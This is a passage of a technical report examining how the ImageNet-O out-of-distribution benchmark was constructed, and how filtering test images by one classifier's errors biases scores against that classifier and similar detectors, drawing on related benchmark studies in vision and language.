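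The filter network had no "background" class for images that show none of the known objects. Basart acknowledges that a network trained with such a class might assign the ImageNet-O photographs to it. The team did not test such networks because ImageNet and most other common classification datasets lack a background class. Training a network with one also requires anomalous images, and elsewhere in the thesis Basart reports that background classes separate out-of-distribution from in-distribution data poorly.

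### Selection by hand

The label "chair", like "dog", can cover a known class, in this case folding chairs. A good classifier should be confident about photographs of folding chairs, so the filter favors some of the images that a benchmark builder most needs to exclude. The people who inspect the candidates have to catch them.

Graduate students did this work for both datasets over several months. Stock and Cissé had reported in 2018 that many ImageNet test photographs contain objects from more than one class, and Basart argues that the usual annotation techniques make such images hard to avoid. The students therefore memorized the class list so they could notice any known object in a photograph without being asked about each class. They kept images that showed a single, recognizable instance of the labeled class.

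Basart writes that the students had to distinguish "several hundred" classes rather than all 1,000. The ID lists for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O together cover 341 classes, 59 of them shared, which would fit. If the students learned only those 341, they were less likely to notice objects from the other 659. Such misses hardly matter under the original protocol, which counts only 200 classes as ID. They matter more to researchers who use all 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) later estimated that 20.2% of the ImageNet-O photographs show an object from one of those classes.

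The final 2,000 images average ten per in-distribution class. Basart explains that anomalies are rarer than ordinary images, and that ten per class matches ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

### What the file names reveal

Neither the paper nor the thesis gives a cutoff for "high confidence", but the released files offer some evidence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, keeps a copy of the dataset, *imagenet-o*, on Hugging Face. Each folder is named with the WordNet identifier of an in-distribution class. The doormat folder holds 16 photographs, whose labels include "cracker", "printed circuit" and "pedestrian crossing". Each file name combines the photograph's original label with a number between 0.9697 and 0.99995.

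The folder and the number are almost certainly the class that the ResNet-50 predicted and its confidence, although the readme has no explanation of either. Other folders fit this reading. On Hugging Face, the folder for chain-link fences contains photographs labeled "herringbone", "net" and "scaffolding". The CAIS folder for croquet balls includes a bowling ball, a cannonball and a chocolate egg.

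Of the 16 numbers in the doormat folder, 14 are above 99% and half are above 99.9%. The lowest is 96.97%, for a shoulder patch. If the team used a single cutoff for the whole collection, it was no higher than 96.97%. It could have been much lower, since the students then chose which candidates to keep.

Two photographs in the dugong folder of the Center for AI Safety copy have the label "Australian sea lion" and a confidence of 99.996%. ImageNet-1K includes a sea lion class, so these animals were not new to the network. The deletion step apparently matched only exact labels, and "Australian sea lion" is a separate, more specific WordNet entry.

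It is also odd that a network trained to recognize sea lions would give dugong nearly all the probability. A likely explanation is that the team computed confidence over only the 200 ID classes, which include dugong but not sea lion. Leaving classes out of the softmax raises the probabilities of those that remain. In the earlier three-class example with logits of 5, 2 and 1, dropping the second class raises the top probability from 93.6% to 98.2%. If this explanation is right, some photographs may have passed the filter only because the correct class was missing from the calculation. The published description refers to confidence in an ImageNet-1K class, which could mean confidence computed over all 1,000 classes or over only the 200.

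The dugong folder also shows that "high-quality" did not mean high resolution. One of its photographs, of a manta ray, is 1.14 kB, while the files in the doormat folder range from 37.6 to 287 kB.

### The better-documented filter for ImageNet-A

Basart describes the making of ImageNet-A in much more detail. Its photographs had to show a known class and still fool the classifier, so the team needed many more images than ImageNet's test set contains. With that set alone, some classes would have had no images left after the first filter. The team instead collected photographs from sites including iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, using the labels and tags that users had added.

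The team filtered these photographs with two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K. The team fine-tuned one on the 200 ImageNet-A classes and used only the 200 relevant logits of the other. Each network classified ten crops of each photograph, which in standard practice are the four corners, the center and a mirror image of each. The team removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly, so one badly placed crop could not explain the errors on the photographs that remained.

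The team also removed a photograph if either network assigned more than 15% confidence to the correct class. This rule excludes near misses, in which the correct class narrowly loses to another. Ordinary adversarial attacks have a similar goal, which is to push confidence in the correct class as low as possible.

Some mistakes were far more common than others. Confusions between Persian cats and lynxes, for example, came up so often that they could have crowded out other errors. The team wanted variety, so they made a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times, and then chose images from it by hand. Basart gives the numbers for one class, dragonflies:

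| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | – |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Shortlist | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one dragonfly photograph in a thousand made it into the dataset, though Basart notes that the team could have chosen hundreds more from the shortlist. If at most 15 photographs could share the same wrong answer, the 1,452 photographs on the shortlist must involve at least 97 different ones.

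### What remains unknown about ImageNet-O

Several of these details have no published equivalent for ImageNet-O:

| Detail | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Two ResNet-50s | One ResNet-50 |
| Crops per photograph | Ten | Not published |
| Confidence rule | At most 15% for the correct class | "High confidence", with no cutoff |
| Limit on repeated mistakes | 15 per confusion | None published |
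| Number of candidates | Published for dragonflies | Not published |
| Final size | 7,500 | 2,000 |

The public files do not supply these missing details. The code repository's readme, by Hendrycks and colleagues, links to the finished datasets and gives a citation. The Center for AI Safety copy consists of the images, two readme files and an archive, with no filtering script. The programs that users discuss on GitHub, eval.py and calibration_tools.py, evaluate models.

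A GitHub user asked in December 2022 which ResNet-50 weights the team had used, and whether they were PyTorch's second version. They could not have been, because PyTorch released that version after ImageNet-O came out. Another user had reported in September 2021 that a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 0% on ImageNet-A. A model with the same weights as the filter would get that score, because the team removed every photograph that the filter classified correctly. The team therefore probably used PyTorch's original weights, at least for ImageNet-A.

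Without a published candidate count, it is hard to estimate how common these errors are. The 2,000 photographs are about one in 6,500 of the source pool, but the ResNet-50 could have classified a far larger share with high confidence, because the number of candidates that the students rejected or never looked at is unknown outside the team. Other researchers also cannot repeat the procedure exactly with a newer network, because the cutoff and crop settings are missing.

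### Changes between versions of the paper

The first version of *Natural Adversarial Examples*, from July 2019, presented only ImageNet-A. A revision in January 2020 added ImageNet-O. The dataset's readme, by Hendrycks and colleagues, and many later papers cite the paper with the year 2019, which makes ImageNet-O look slightly older than it is. The final version appeared in 2021 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

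An early version of "Natural Adversarial Examples" that included ImageNet-O used the title phrase for the images in both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. The later version kept the title but mostly calls the images "adversarially filtered examples". The newer term is more accurate because it describes how the team selected the images, which was by their effect on a classifier.

The experiments also changed. The early version trained a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, from scratch on 200 classes to see whether adversarial training or artistic restyling of the training images helped. The later version tests more ways of altering training images, newer network designs, and pretraining on larger datasets.

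Some ImageNet-O scores also differ between versions. ResNeXt-50 had an AUPR of 16.4% in the early version and 17.6% in the later supplement. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 1.3% to 4.8%, so the two versions probably used differently trained networks. The early version also reported that Squeeze-and-Excitation, an added component that reweights a network's features, raised the AUPR of a ResNet-152 from 17.2% to 17.9%. The supplement gives those two figures for the smaller ResNet-101, and 18.0% and 18.7% for ResNet-152. These differences are small, but most of the scores are also close to the chance level of 16.67%.

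The supplement mistakenly prints two different lists under the heading for ImageNet-A's classes, which could mislead anyone repeating the ImageNet-A test. The first list includes snow leopard, which the team had avoided because it is a rare class. The second, which begins with stingray, matches the list in the early version.

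## What filtering against one classifier does to the scores

A test built from one classifier's mistakes is bound to give that classifier a low score. It also lowers other classifiers' scores, by an amount that depends on how similar their mistakes are to the first classifier's.

### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose a classifier's confidence scores for OOD images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for ID images follow a bell curve with mean 1.2 and the same standard deviation. (The scale is arbitrary, so these are not probabilities.) The difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score has mean 1.2 and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

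AUROC = Φ(1.2 / √2) = Φ(0.85) = 80%

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A benchmark builder now uses this classifier as the filter model and keeps only the 1% of OOD images with the highest scores, which are those above 2.33. The kept images have a mean score of 2.67, more than twice the ID mean, and a variance of only 0.10. Treating their scores as another bell curve gives

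AUROC ≈ Φ((1.2 − 2.67) / √(1 + 0.10)) = Φ(−1.40) = 8%

The classifier is exactly as good as it was before, but its AUROC has fallen from 80% to 8%.

Next, a new classifier takes the same test. Its scores follow the same two bell curves, so on unfiltered images its AUROC is also 80%. Let ρ be the correlation between the two classifiers' scores for the same OOD images. The new classifier's score for an OOD image is then ρ times the filter model's score, plus an independent random part with variance 1 − ρ². On the kept images its scores have mean 2.67ρ and variance 1 − 0.90ρ², so

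AUROC ≈ Φ((1.2 − 2.67ρ) / √(2 − 0.90ρ²))

At a correlation of 0.6, the kept images have a mean score of 1.60, and the AUROC is Φ(−0.31), or 38%.

| Correlation with the filter model | AUROC on unfiltered images | AUROC on filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 22% |
| 1 | 80% | 8% |

A new classifier that has no correlation with the filter model still scores 80%, because the filtered images are effectively a random sample for it. At a correlation of about 0.45, it does no better than guessing. A looser filter lowers scores less. If the builder keeps the top 10% of images instead of the top 1%, the filter model scores about 30% and a classifier with a correlation of 0.6 scores about 54%.

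The filter can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. A classifier whose ID scores have a mean of 1.6 has an AUROC of 87% on unfiltered images, but 50% on the filtered set if its correlation with the filter model is 0.6. A weaker classifier, with an unfiltered AUROC of 80% and a correlation of 0.2, scores 68% on the filtered set and appears much better.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend ImageNet-O by pointing out that its images also fool networks that weren't used in the filtering, including transformers, whose design is very different from ResNet-50's. They conclude that current networks share weaknesses. In the example, a shared weakness is a positive correlation, so their result is good evidence that the correlation is well above zero. But the same correlation causes the handicap, and we can't tell from a low score on the filtered set how much the handicap lowered it. Some of the correlation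 may not be a weakness, because good classifiers should also agree about any known objects that the students missed.

### ResNet-50 among 525 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers on ImageNet-O, using MSP as the confidence score. ResNet-50 came last, and many of the others did quite well. More accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors in the study, but accuracy alone would not have put ResNet-50 last, because the 525 included small networks such as MobileNets, which are generally less accurate.

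More evidence comes from comparing ImageNet-O with ImageNet-OOD, which no classifier filtered. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky chose the classes by hand and then reviewed the images for labeling errors (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023). *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) gives scores for eight networks on both sets. ResNet-50's AUROC was 6.1 points lower on ImageNet-O (79.5%) than on ImageNet-OOD (85.6%). The other seven networks scored between 0.4 points lower and 2.6 points higher on ImageNet-O.

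These scores appear to come from the best of several detectors for each network, which would explain why ResNet-50 is so far above chance. The comparison is confounded because the other seven networks are newer designs and several were trained on much more data. Even so, only the network used for filtering shows the loss.

Galil and colleagues also criticize ImageNet-O for having only one level of difficulty. A developer of an entertainment app may care about typical unfamiliar objects, while a developer of a medical system may care about the most confusing ones.

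### A separate benchmark for every classifier

Their alternative builds a new set of tests for each classifier and each confidence score:

1. Start with the classes of ImageNet-21K. Remove those in ImageNet-1K, together with their broader and narrower classes. Also remove duplicates ("hen" appears twice under different identifiers) and objects that usually appear with a known one, as pool tables do with pool balls.
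2. Drop every class with fewer than 200 images. Draw 200 images at random from each remaining class, 150 for estimating its difficulty and 50 for testing.
3. Run the classifier on the 150 images and average its confidence. This average is the class's severity score.
4. Sort the classes from the lowest severity score to the highest, and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, one class at a time. A list of N classes gives N − 999 windows.
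5. Choose eleven windows, at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. These are severity levels 0 to 10. Test the classifier on the 50 reserved images of each class in the window, with ImageNet's validation images as the ID side.

Each level has 50,000 OOD images, as many as the validation set. The sliding window is a shortcut, since 20,000 classes can form about 10¹⁷²² different groups of 1,000, too many to test.

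Reserving separate images for the test removes part of the selection effect. If a class enters a hard level because its 150 images happened to get unusually high confidence, its other 50 images will probably be more typical. ImageNet-O has no such safeguard, because the same high confidence that qualified a photograph for the set also lowers the filter model's score in the test.

By default, the tests keep pairs of species that only an expert could tell apart. For example, the viceroy butterfly is OOD but closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet-1K class, and every classifier labeled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. Users can exclude such species, as well as manufactured objects that look alike, such as cue balls and ping-pong balls.

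Detection fell to nearly chance at level 10. A large vision transformer, ViT-L/32-384, was the best classifier at every level. HyperAI's leaderboard page *Classification On Imagenet C Ood Class Out Of* lists its AUROC with MaxLogit as 99.6% at level 0, 96.3% at level 5 and 77.5% at level 10.

Several findings depend on having more than one level. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, helped more than the other training methods at most levels above 3. Up to level 3, pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more than distillation. The best version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, beat 96% of the other models on average but was below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suggest that CLIP has trouble with classes that have similar names, such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly".

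Difficulty varies a great deal between models, which is the most important finding for ImageNet-O. Most OOD classes appeared at every severity level for at least one model. With 525 models this is a fairly weak standard, because one unusual network can put a class at an unexpected level. A few classes, including the viceroy, were hard for most or all models, at level 10, but one network's confidence does not show which classes these are.

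Galil and colleagues also report that models rank similarly from level to level, so a few levels are usually enough to choose a model. The rank correlation between neighboring levels is above 0.96, except between levels 9 and 10, where it is 0.81. But it falls to 0.58 between levels 5 and 10 and to 0.38 between levels 0 and 10, so anyone who cares about the most confusing objects should test on the hardest level directly.

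### Can models be compared on different tests?

The obvious objection is that each model is now tested on different classes. If one classifier scores 60% at level 10 and another scores 55%, the second might only have faced harder classes.

Galil and colleagues reply in an appendix that a fixed set of classes is the less fair choice, because whoever picks the set decides whose weaknesses it tests. Their method asks how well each model copes with what is hardest for that model. They add a proof that scores at level 10 can still be compared. Let Z be model A's hardest group of classes and K be model B's, and suppose A does better on Z than B does on K:

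AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K)

The first step holds because Z is model A's hardest group, so A does at least as well on K as on Z. Model A therefore beats model B on K, where both are tested on the same classes. The same argument, reversed, applies to the easiest groups, at level 0.

The proof compares detectors only by their worst cases. Suppose A scores 60% on Z and B scores 55% on K. A must then score at least 60% on K, but B might score 90% on Z, far above A. A's worst case is therefore better than B's, which is useful to know but does not make A the better detector overall. The proof also does not cover levels 1 to 9, which are included in averages over all eleven levels.

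The first step also has a gap. The method picks the group with the highest mean confidence, and the proof assumes that this group has the lowest AUROC, which is not always true. Suppose all ID images have confidence between 0.65 and 0.9. If every image in an OOD class gets 0.6, the class has a mean of 0.6 and the detector separates it perfectly. If another class has half its images at 0.95 and half at 0.05, its mean is only 0.5, but its AUROC is 50%. Sorting by mean confidence would rank the first class as harder, even though the detector does worse on the second.

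Sorting classes by their own AUROC against the ID images would fix this. The top 1,000 would then be the hardest possible group, apart from sampling error, because the AUROC of a group of equally large classes is the average of their individual AUROCs. In practice, this order is probably similar to the method's current one, so the difference matters less than the limit to worst cases.

Ambiguous labels also cause problems at the hard end. Yang and colleagues point out that the tests count "basin" as OOD, although many of its photographs look just like those in ImageNet-1K's "lakeside" class. A classifier that confidently labels such a photograph "lakeside" has made no real mistake, but its confidence moves "basin" toward a harder level. So although model-specific tests remove the bias toward ResNet-50, they tend to collect known objects, as ImageNet-O does.

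Zhang and colleagues avoid both kinds of selection in OpenOOD v1.5. They keep existing datasets whole and call a dataset hard if detectors in general do badly on it. Their hard group for ImageNet-1K leaves out ImageNet-O. It contains SSB-hard, a set of photographs from ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, a smaller set whose makers inspected every photograph for known objects. All models are tested on the same images, and no image was included because one particular network misjudged it.

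### Bias against one kind of score

The filter used ResNet-50's MSP, so it should hurt MSP's scores more than other detectors' scores. Wang and colleagues tested nine detectors on BiT, the ResNet variant, with both ImageNet-O and their own OpenImage-O, which people labeled without regard to model confidence. Three of them have not appeared earlier in this report. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing MSP. KL Matching compares an image's full set of class probabilities with the average set for each class. ReAct clips unusually large feature values and then computes the energy. The table gives AUROC scores.

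| Detector | Based on | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | 84.2% | 57.1% | −27.0 |
| KL Matching | Probabilities | 89.0% | 65.7% | −23.3 |
| MaxLogit | Logits | 85.7% | 63.0% | −22.7 |
| ODIN | Probabilities | 85.6% | 63.0% | −22.6 |
| ReAct | Clipped features, then logits | 88.9% | 67.1% | −21.9 |
| Energy | Logits | 84.8% | 63.6% | −21.2 |
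| ViM | Features and logits | 91.5% | 83.9% | −7.7 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 83.1% | 80.4% | −2.7 |
| Residual | Features | 80.6% | 81.6% | +1.0 |

MSP leads Residual by 3.6 points on OpenImage-O and trails it by 24.5 on ImageNet-O. As the selection effect predicts, MSP loses the most, other scores that depend on the logits lose nearly as much, and the two scores that use only features hardly change. The correlation in the artificial example can be between two scores as well as between two networks, and the correlation between Residual and MSP is evidently small.

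Wang and colleagues instead attribute the results to information lost when the network converts features to logits. They cite earlier work in which researchers altered images drastically, but in ways that mostly changed the part of the feature vector that doesn't affect the logits. The altered images looked unlike any training image, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

The texture set supports this explanation. No classifier filtered it, yet Residual still beats MSP there by 97.7% to 79.8%, so feature-based detectors can have a large lead without filtering. However, the texture close-ups have much larger residuals than the other sets. Residuals are similar on ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, and the Residual detector does about equally well on both, as expected. Filtering better explains why MSP drops by 27 points between them, since the last layer discards the same information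 on both sets.

The two explanations also fit together. Because Residual uses information that the logits lack, a filter based on the logits leaves it almost untouched.

Results from other networks suggest some of each. The table shows Residual's lead over MSP for the four networks in the study that were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Residual's lead on OpenImage-O | Residual's lead on ImageNet-O |
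|---|---|---|
| BiT | −3.6 | 24.5 |
| RepVGG | −2.6 | 13.5 |
| ResNet-50d | 3.1 | 25.0 |
| DeiT | 4.0 | 10.9 |

On ResNet-50d and DeiT, Residual is ahead even on OpenImage-O, so filtering cannot be the whole reason for its lead. But the lead is larger on ImageNet-O for every network. It grows by 22 points for ResNet-50d, a close relative of the filter model, and by only 7 for DeiT, a transformer. That is the order one would expect if the lead depends on similarity to the filter model, though four networks are too few to settle it. (Readers who consult the original should know that its figure of 95.30% for ViM on DeiT and ImageNet-O is probably a misprint. The printed average implies 75.30%.)

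Filtering seems to handicap logit-based detectors in general, and MSP not much more than the others. Hendrycks and colleagues found MaxLogit slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-O across more than ten models, and on ResNet-50d both MaxLogit and Energy score below MSP. Galil and colleagues rebuilt all eleven levels of their own tests whenever they changed the confidence score, because levels built with MSP might favor other scores. On these rebuilt tests, ODIN improved results for most models, while MaxLogit worsened them for most but helped vision transformers considerably.

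An experiment could separate the two explanations. After people had removed every photograph of a known object from a pool of ImageNet-21K images, it would draw three test sets from the rest: a random sample, the photographs with the highest MSP, and those with the smallest residual. If discarded feature information is the main cause, Residual should clearly outperform MSP on the random sample. If filtering is the main cause, the two should perform similarly on the random sample, but Residual should do better on the set filtered by MSP, and MSP on the set filtered by residual. Repeating the filtering with a second network would show how much of the effect is specific to ResNet-50.

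ImageNet-OOD is close to the random sample, and Yang and colleagues found that newer detectors, including feature-based ones, improve very little on MSP when tested on it. This favors the filtering explanation but is not conclusive, because the dataset excludes all living things, as well as classes that people might confuse with known ones.

Wang and colleagues also use their table to measure each dataset's "hackability", which they define as the gap between the best detector's AUROC and the average of all nine. The gap is 14.39 points for ImageNet-O, 10.52 for the texture set, 6.06 for the iNaturalist species and 5.61 for OpenImage-O. They argue that a large gap means a dataset covers a narrow range of images and a specialized method can easily raise scores on it.

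Narrow coverage is a natural explanation for the texture set but a doubtful one for ImageNet-O. The six detectors that rely on logits or probabilities average 63.2% on ImageNet-O, and the three that use features directly average 81.9%. A filter that lowers the scores of six of the nine detectors lowers the average and widens the gap, however varied the photographs are. The measure also depends on which detectors are compared, and ImageNet-O would seem less hackable with fewer logit-based ones. The measure is still a useful warning, because a researcher can raise the ImageNet-O score a great deal by switching from logits to features, while the same change on BiT lowers the score on OpenImage-O.

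### The same dispute over language benchmarks

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the fairness of filtering more systematically on language models, by changing only the filter model. They applied AFLite, the method behind WinoGrande, to four English test sets. Two of these, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter, running AFLite on that model's internal representations, and then tested all 18 on the remaining questions. They trained the tested models separately from the copies used for filtering.

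Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. A model nearly always ranked several places lower on a test filtered with the same pretrained model, and never ranked higher. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

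Hendrycks and colleagues present the transfer of ImageNet-O's difficulty to other networks as a strength, in contrast to filtered language data, whose difficulty did not always carry over to weaker models. Phang and colleagues found that filtered questions were harder for nearly all models but still disproportionately hard for the model used to filter them. Transfer to other networks therefore does not show that a test is fair to the filter model.

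Filtering also selected questions that people disagreed about. Five annotators had judged each MNLI and SNLI question, and they agreed less on the remaining questions when the filter model was stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. ImageNet-O's filter carries a similar risk, since it favors photographs that contain an object from one of the classifier's training classes.

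Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in tests that people write to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of one such test, ANLI, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at about chance on these rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance, much as the filter model does in the artificial example. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because only a few such datasets were available.

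Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, go further, arguing that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. (Bowman also co-wrote the Phang paper, so the two critiques are not independent.) They worry mainly about incentives. A new model can top the ranking by making fewer errors than the filter model, but it can also do so by merely making different errors, because the test contains no examples of them. Developers could exploit this by avoiding the filter model's training data. The artificial example shows how strong the incentive can be, since the weaker classifier with unusual errors beat the better one by 68% to 50%.

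Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering removes the examples the filter model already handles well. A later model could get worse on such examples without losing any points. ImageNet-O leaves out all the unfamiliar objects that ResNet-50 handled correctly, so a new detector might fail on them unnoticed. This is a good reason to report results on an unfiltered test alongside ImageNet-O.

The case for adversarial data rests on the flaws of ordinary benchmarks. "Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP," which introduces a platform where people write questions to fool a model, argues that standard tests saturate, contain artifacts and can mislead. Bowman and Dahl agree, but would fix these problems with better-designed, more carefully labeled and larger tests. They also think occasional competitions could be useful for comparing how hard it is to find each system's failures. Such competitions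 treat the systems alike because each one faces examples aimed at it.

Their discussion of test size gives one reason to filter. A few thousand questions can reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. If most OOD images are easy, a small unfiltered set will not distinguish good detectors from one another. Filtering discards the easy images and keeps the test small, which considerably reduces the work for graduate students inspecting photographs by hand.

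Phang and colleagues take a milder position than Bowman and Dahl. They note that some of the reshuffling is expected, because models that all score near chance will change rank by luck. They consider adversarial tests viable if researchers evaluate many different models and do not use the filter model to judge how hard the test is. For ImageNet-O, that means treating ResNet-50's score as a product of the filter, although ResNet-50 is one of the most common networks in this literature.

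Another suggestion is to filter with several different models at once, which would spread the handicap across them instead of placing it on one. This would take more compute, and it would not fix disputed labels, because several good classifiers would all be confident about a photograph that is labeled out-of-distribution but really shows a folding chair.

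## Testing whether low-level statistics really are matched

ImageNet-O should differ from ImageNet-1K in its classes and in little else, but Hendrycks and colleagues published no measurement of how well it meets this goal. They did report a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 50.40 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set, compared with about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. No one appears to have published an FID for ImageNet-O since.

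### What FID measures

To compute FID, a researcher passes two sets of images through Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, and records 2,048 feature values for each image. Each set then has a mean feature vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. FID treats both sets as bell-shaped clouds and measures the distance between them:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

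Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so two sets with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 2 have an FID of 2.

Inception-V3 learned these features to classify ImageNet images, so FID depends strongly on which ImageNet classes appear. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed this with generated portraits in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. From 250,000 generated faces, they drew a sample of 50,000, weighted so that its features matched those of real portraits. FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, with no clear improvement in the faces. The distance fell by only 4% when they computed it with features from CLIP, which was trained on captions instead of ImageNet labels. ImageNet has no class for faces, and FID was responding largely to objects such as seat belts and bow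 ties.

FID also responds to style. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, found that text-to-image generators given ImageNet class names produced images farther from ImageNet than those from the best generators trained on it. Style is a likely reason, since the classes were right. In another test, a synthetic set needed at least 800 of the 1,000 classes to come as close to ImageNet as a random sample of all classes.

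An FID for ImageNet-O would therefore be hard to interpret, because ImageNet-O's classes differ from ImageNet-1K's by design. ImageNet-A's FID of 50 is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because the choice of classes, the new sources and the filter all affect it.

ImageNet-O's 2,000 images are also slightly too few for FID. The documentation for common FID programs recommends at least 2,048, and 2,000 images cannot fully determine a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Kernel Inception Distance compares the same features without assuming they are normally distributed, has an unbiased estimator, and needs fewer images.

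### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues took a more direct approach. They designed ImageNet-OOD, which draws on the same parent collection, to keep covariate shift to a minimum. They narrowed the classes in this order:

1. They started from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K and removed every ImageNet-1K class, together with its broader and narrower terms in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" was dropped because it includes ice cream, a known class.
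2. They removed everything that WordNet lists under "organism", where biological and everyday categories overlap. WordNet does not list cattle under "herbivore", for example, although photographs of herbivores show cattle. This left 5,074 classes.
3. They kept only the 2,874 classes that share a direct parent with an ImageNet-1K class, as "oven" does with "microwave".
4. They compared example images from each remaining class with its ImageNet-1K siblings and picked 1,000 classes that people can tell apart from them. A viola looks too much like a violin to qualify.
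5. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as a new variety of something it knows. If a network has learned only dogs and vehicles, it may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably an unfamiliar kind of animal instead of a new class.
6. They inspected the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet-1K's validation images in a ResNet-50's features, and removed lookalike images and classes.

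The remaining 637 classes have about 50 images each. Manual selection took 20 hours and the final review another six. Comparing only siblings reduced the number of class pairs from about five million to 13,831, which still left only about five seconds per pair.

This shortcut assumes that classes in different branches of WordNet rarely look alike. "Aqualung" is an exception: it is a piece of diving equipment, but nearly all its photographs show a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Yang and colleagues caught it only in the last step, so they may have missed others. The "organism" rule was also incomplete. The published list has no animals, but it includes people and plants, such as "astronaut", "nurse" and "pumpkin".

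### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar styles

Yang and colleagues used the new set to test whether detectors respond more to new objects or to new styles. For new styles, they used ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes.

A fair comparison needs images that are about equally far from ImageNet-1K. Researchers measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1K image, using a network trained without labels on PASS, a separate collection of photographs. They then divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance, computed each group's AUROC against ImageNet-1K, and fitted a line relating AUROC to distance.

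Energy detected the renditions in ImageNet-R more easily than the new objects in ImageNet-OOD. Its fitted line starts at about 86% for ImageNet-R and 77% for ImageNet-OOD, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. ViM and ReAct show the same pattern, but MSP's intervals overlap.

Distances measured with the PASS network may understate differences in style, because its training method, MoCo-v2, teaches it to give similar features to cropped, blurred and recolored copies of one photograph. ImageNet-R may therefore differ from ImageNet-1K more than these distances indicate, but that would still mean the detectors were responding to style.

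In one example, a ResNet-50 recognized an ostrich in a photograph with nearly 100% confidence, and with 98% confidence after Yang and colleagues zoomed in. Before the zoom, all four detectors scored the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Afterward, the figure fell to 95.3% for MSP, 83.7% for Energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct, although the object and the prediction were the same.

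### Untrained networks as a probe

An untrained ResNet-50 has random weights and has learned no classes, so it cannot identify an object as new. It still responds to low-level statistics, because even random filters react differently to sharp and blurred edges, and these differences carry through to the logits. If a detector can separate two sets of images using such a network, the sets probably differ in ways that have little to do with recognizing objects.

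Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s. The detectors ranked blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD, with AUROCs above 50%, and noisy ones as ID, with AUROCs below 50%. They also tended to rank ImageNet-R's renditions as ID. An AUROC well away from 50% in either direction reveals a difference in image statistics. But on ImageNet-OOD, the detectors stayed close to chance. Results were similar on two other network designs, except for ViM's on one of them.

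This is the best published evidence that a set drawn from ImageNet-21K can match ImageNet-1K's low-level statistics. It is not conclusive, because each detector reduces an image to one number, and two sets can differ in ways that don't affect that number.

Yang and colleagues also treat the results as a failure of the detectors, arguing that no image is in-distribution for an untrained network. That argument is reasonable for MSP but less convincing for detectors such as ViM, which also use the features of ImageNet's training images. Even when the network's weights are random, those features give ViM a reference set, and blurred photographs differ from it.

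### Detector scores and two definitions of success

Yang and colleagues next tested nine detectors on 13 trained convolutional networks. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. Max-Cosine compares the direction of an image's feature vector with each class's weights. ASH-B sets small feature values to zero before computing the score. The table gives average AUROC.

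| Detector | OpenImage-O, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
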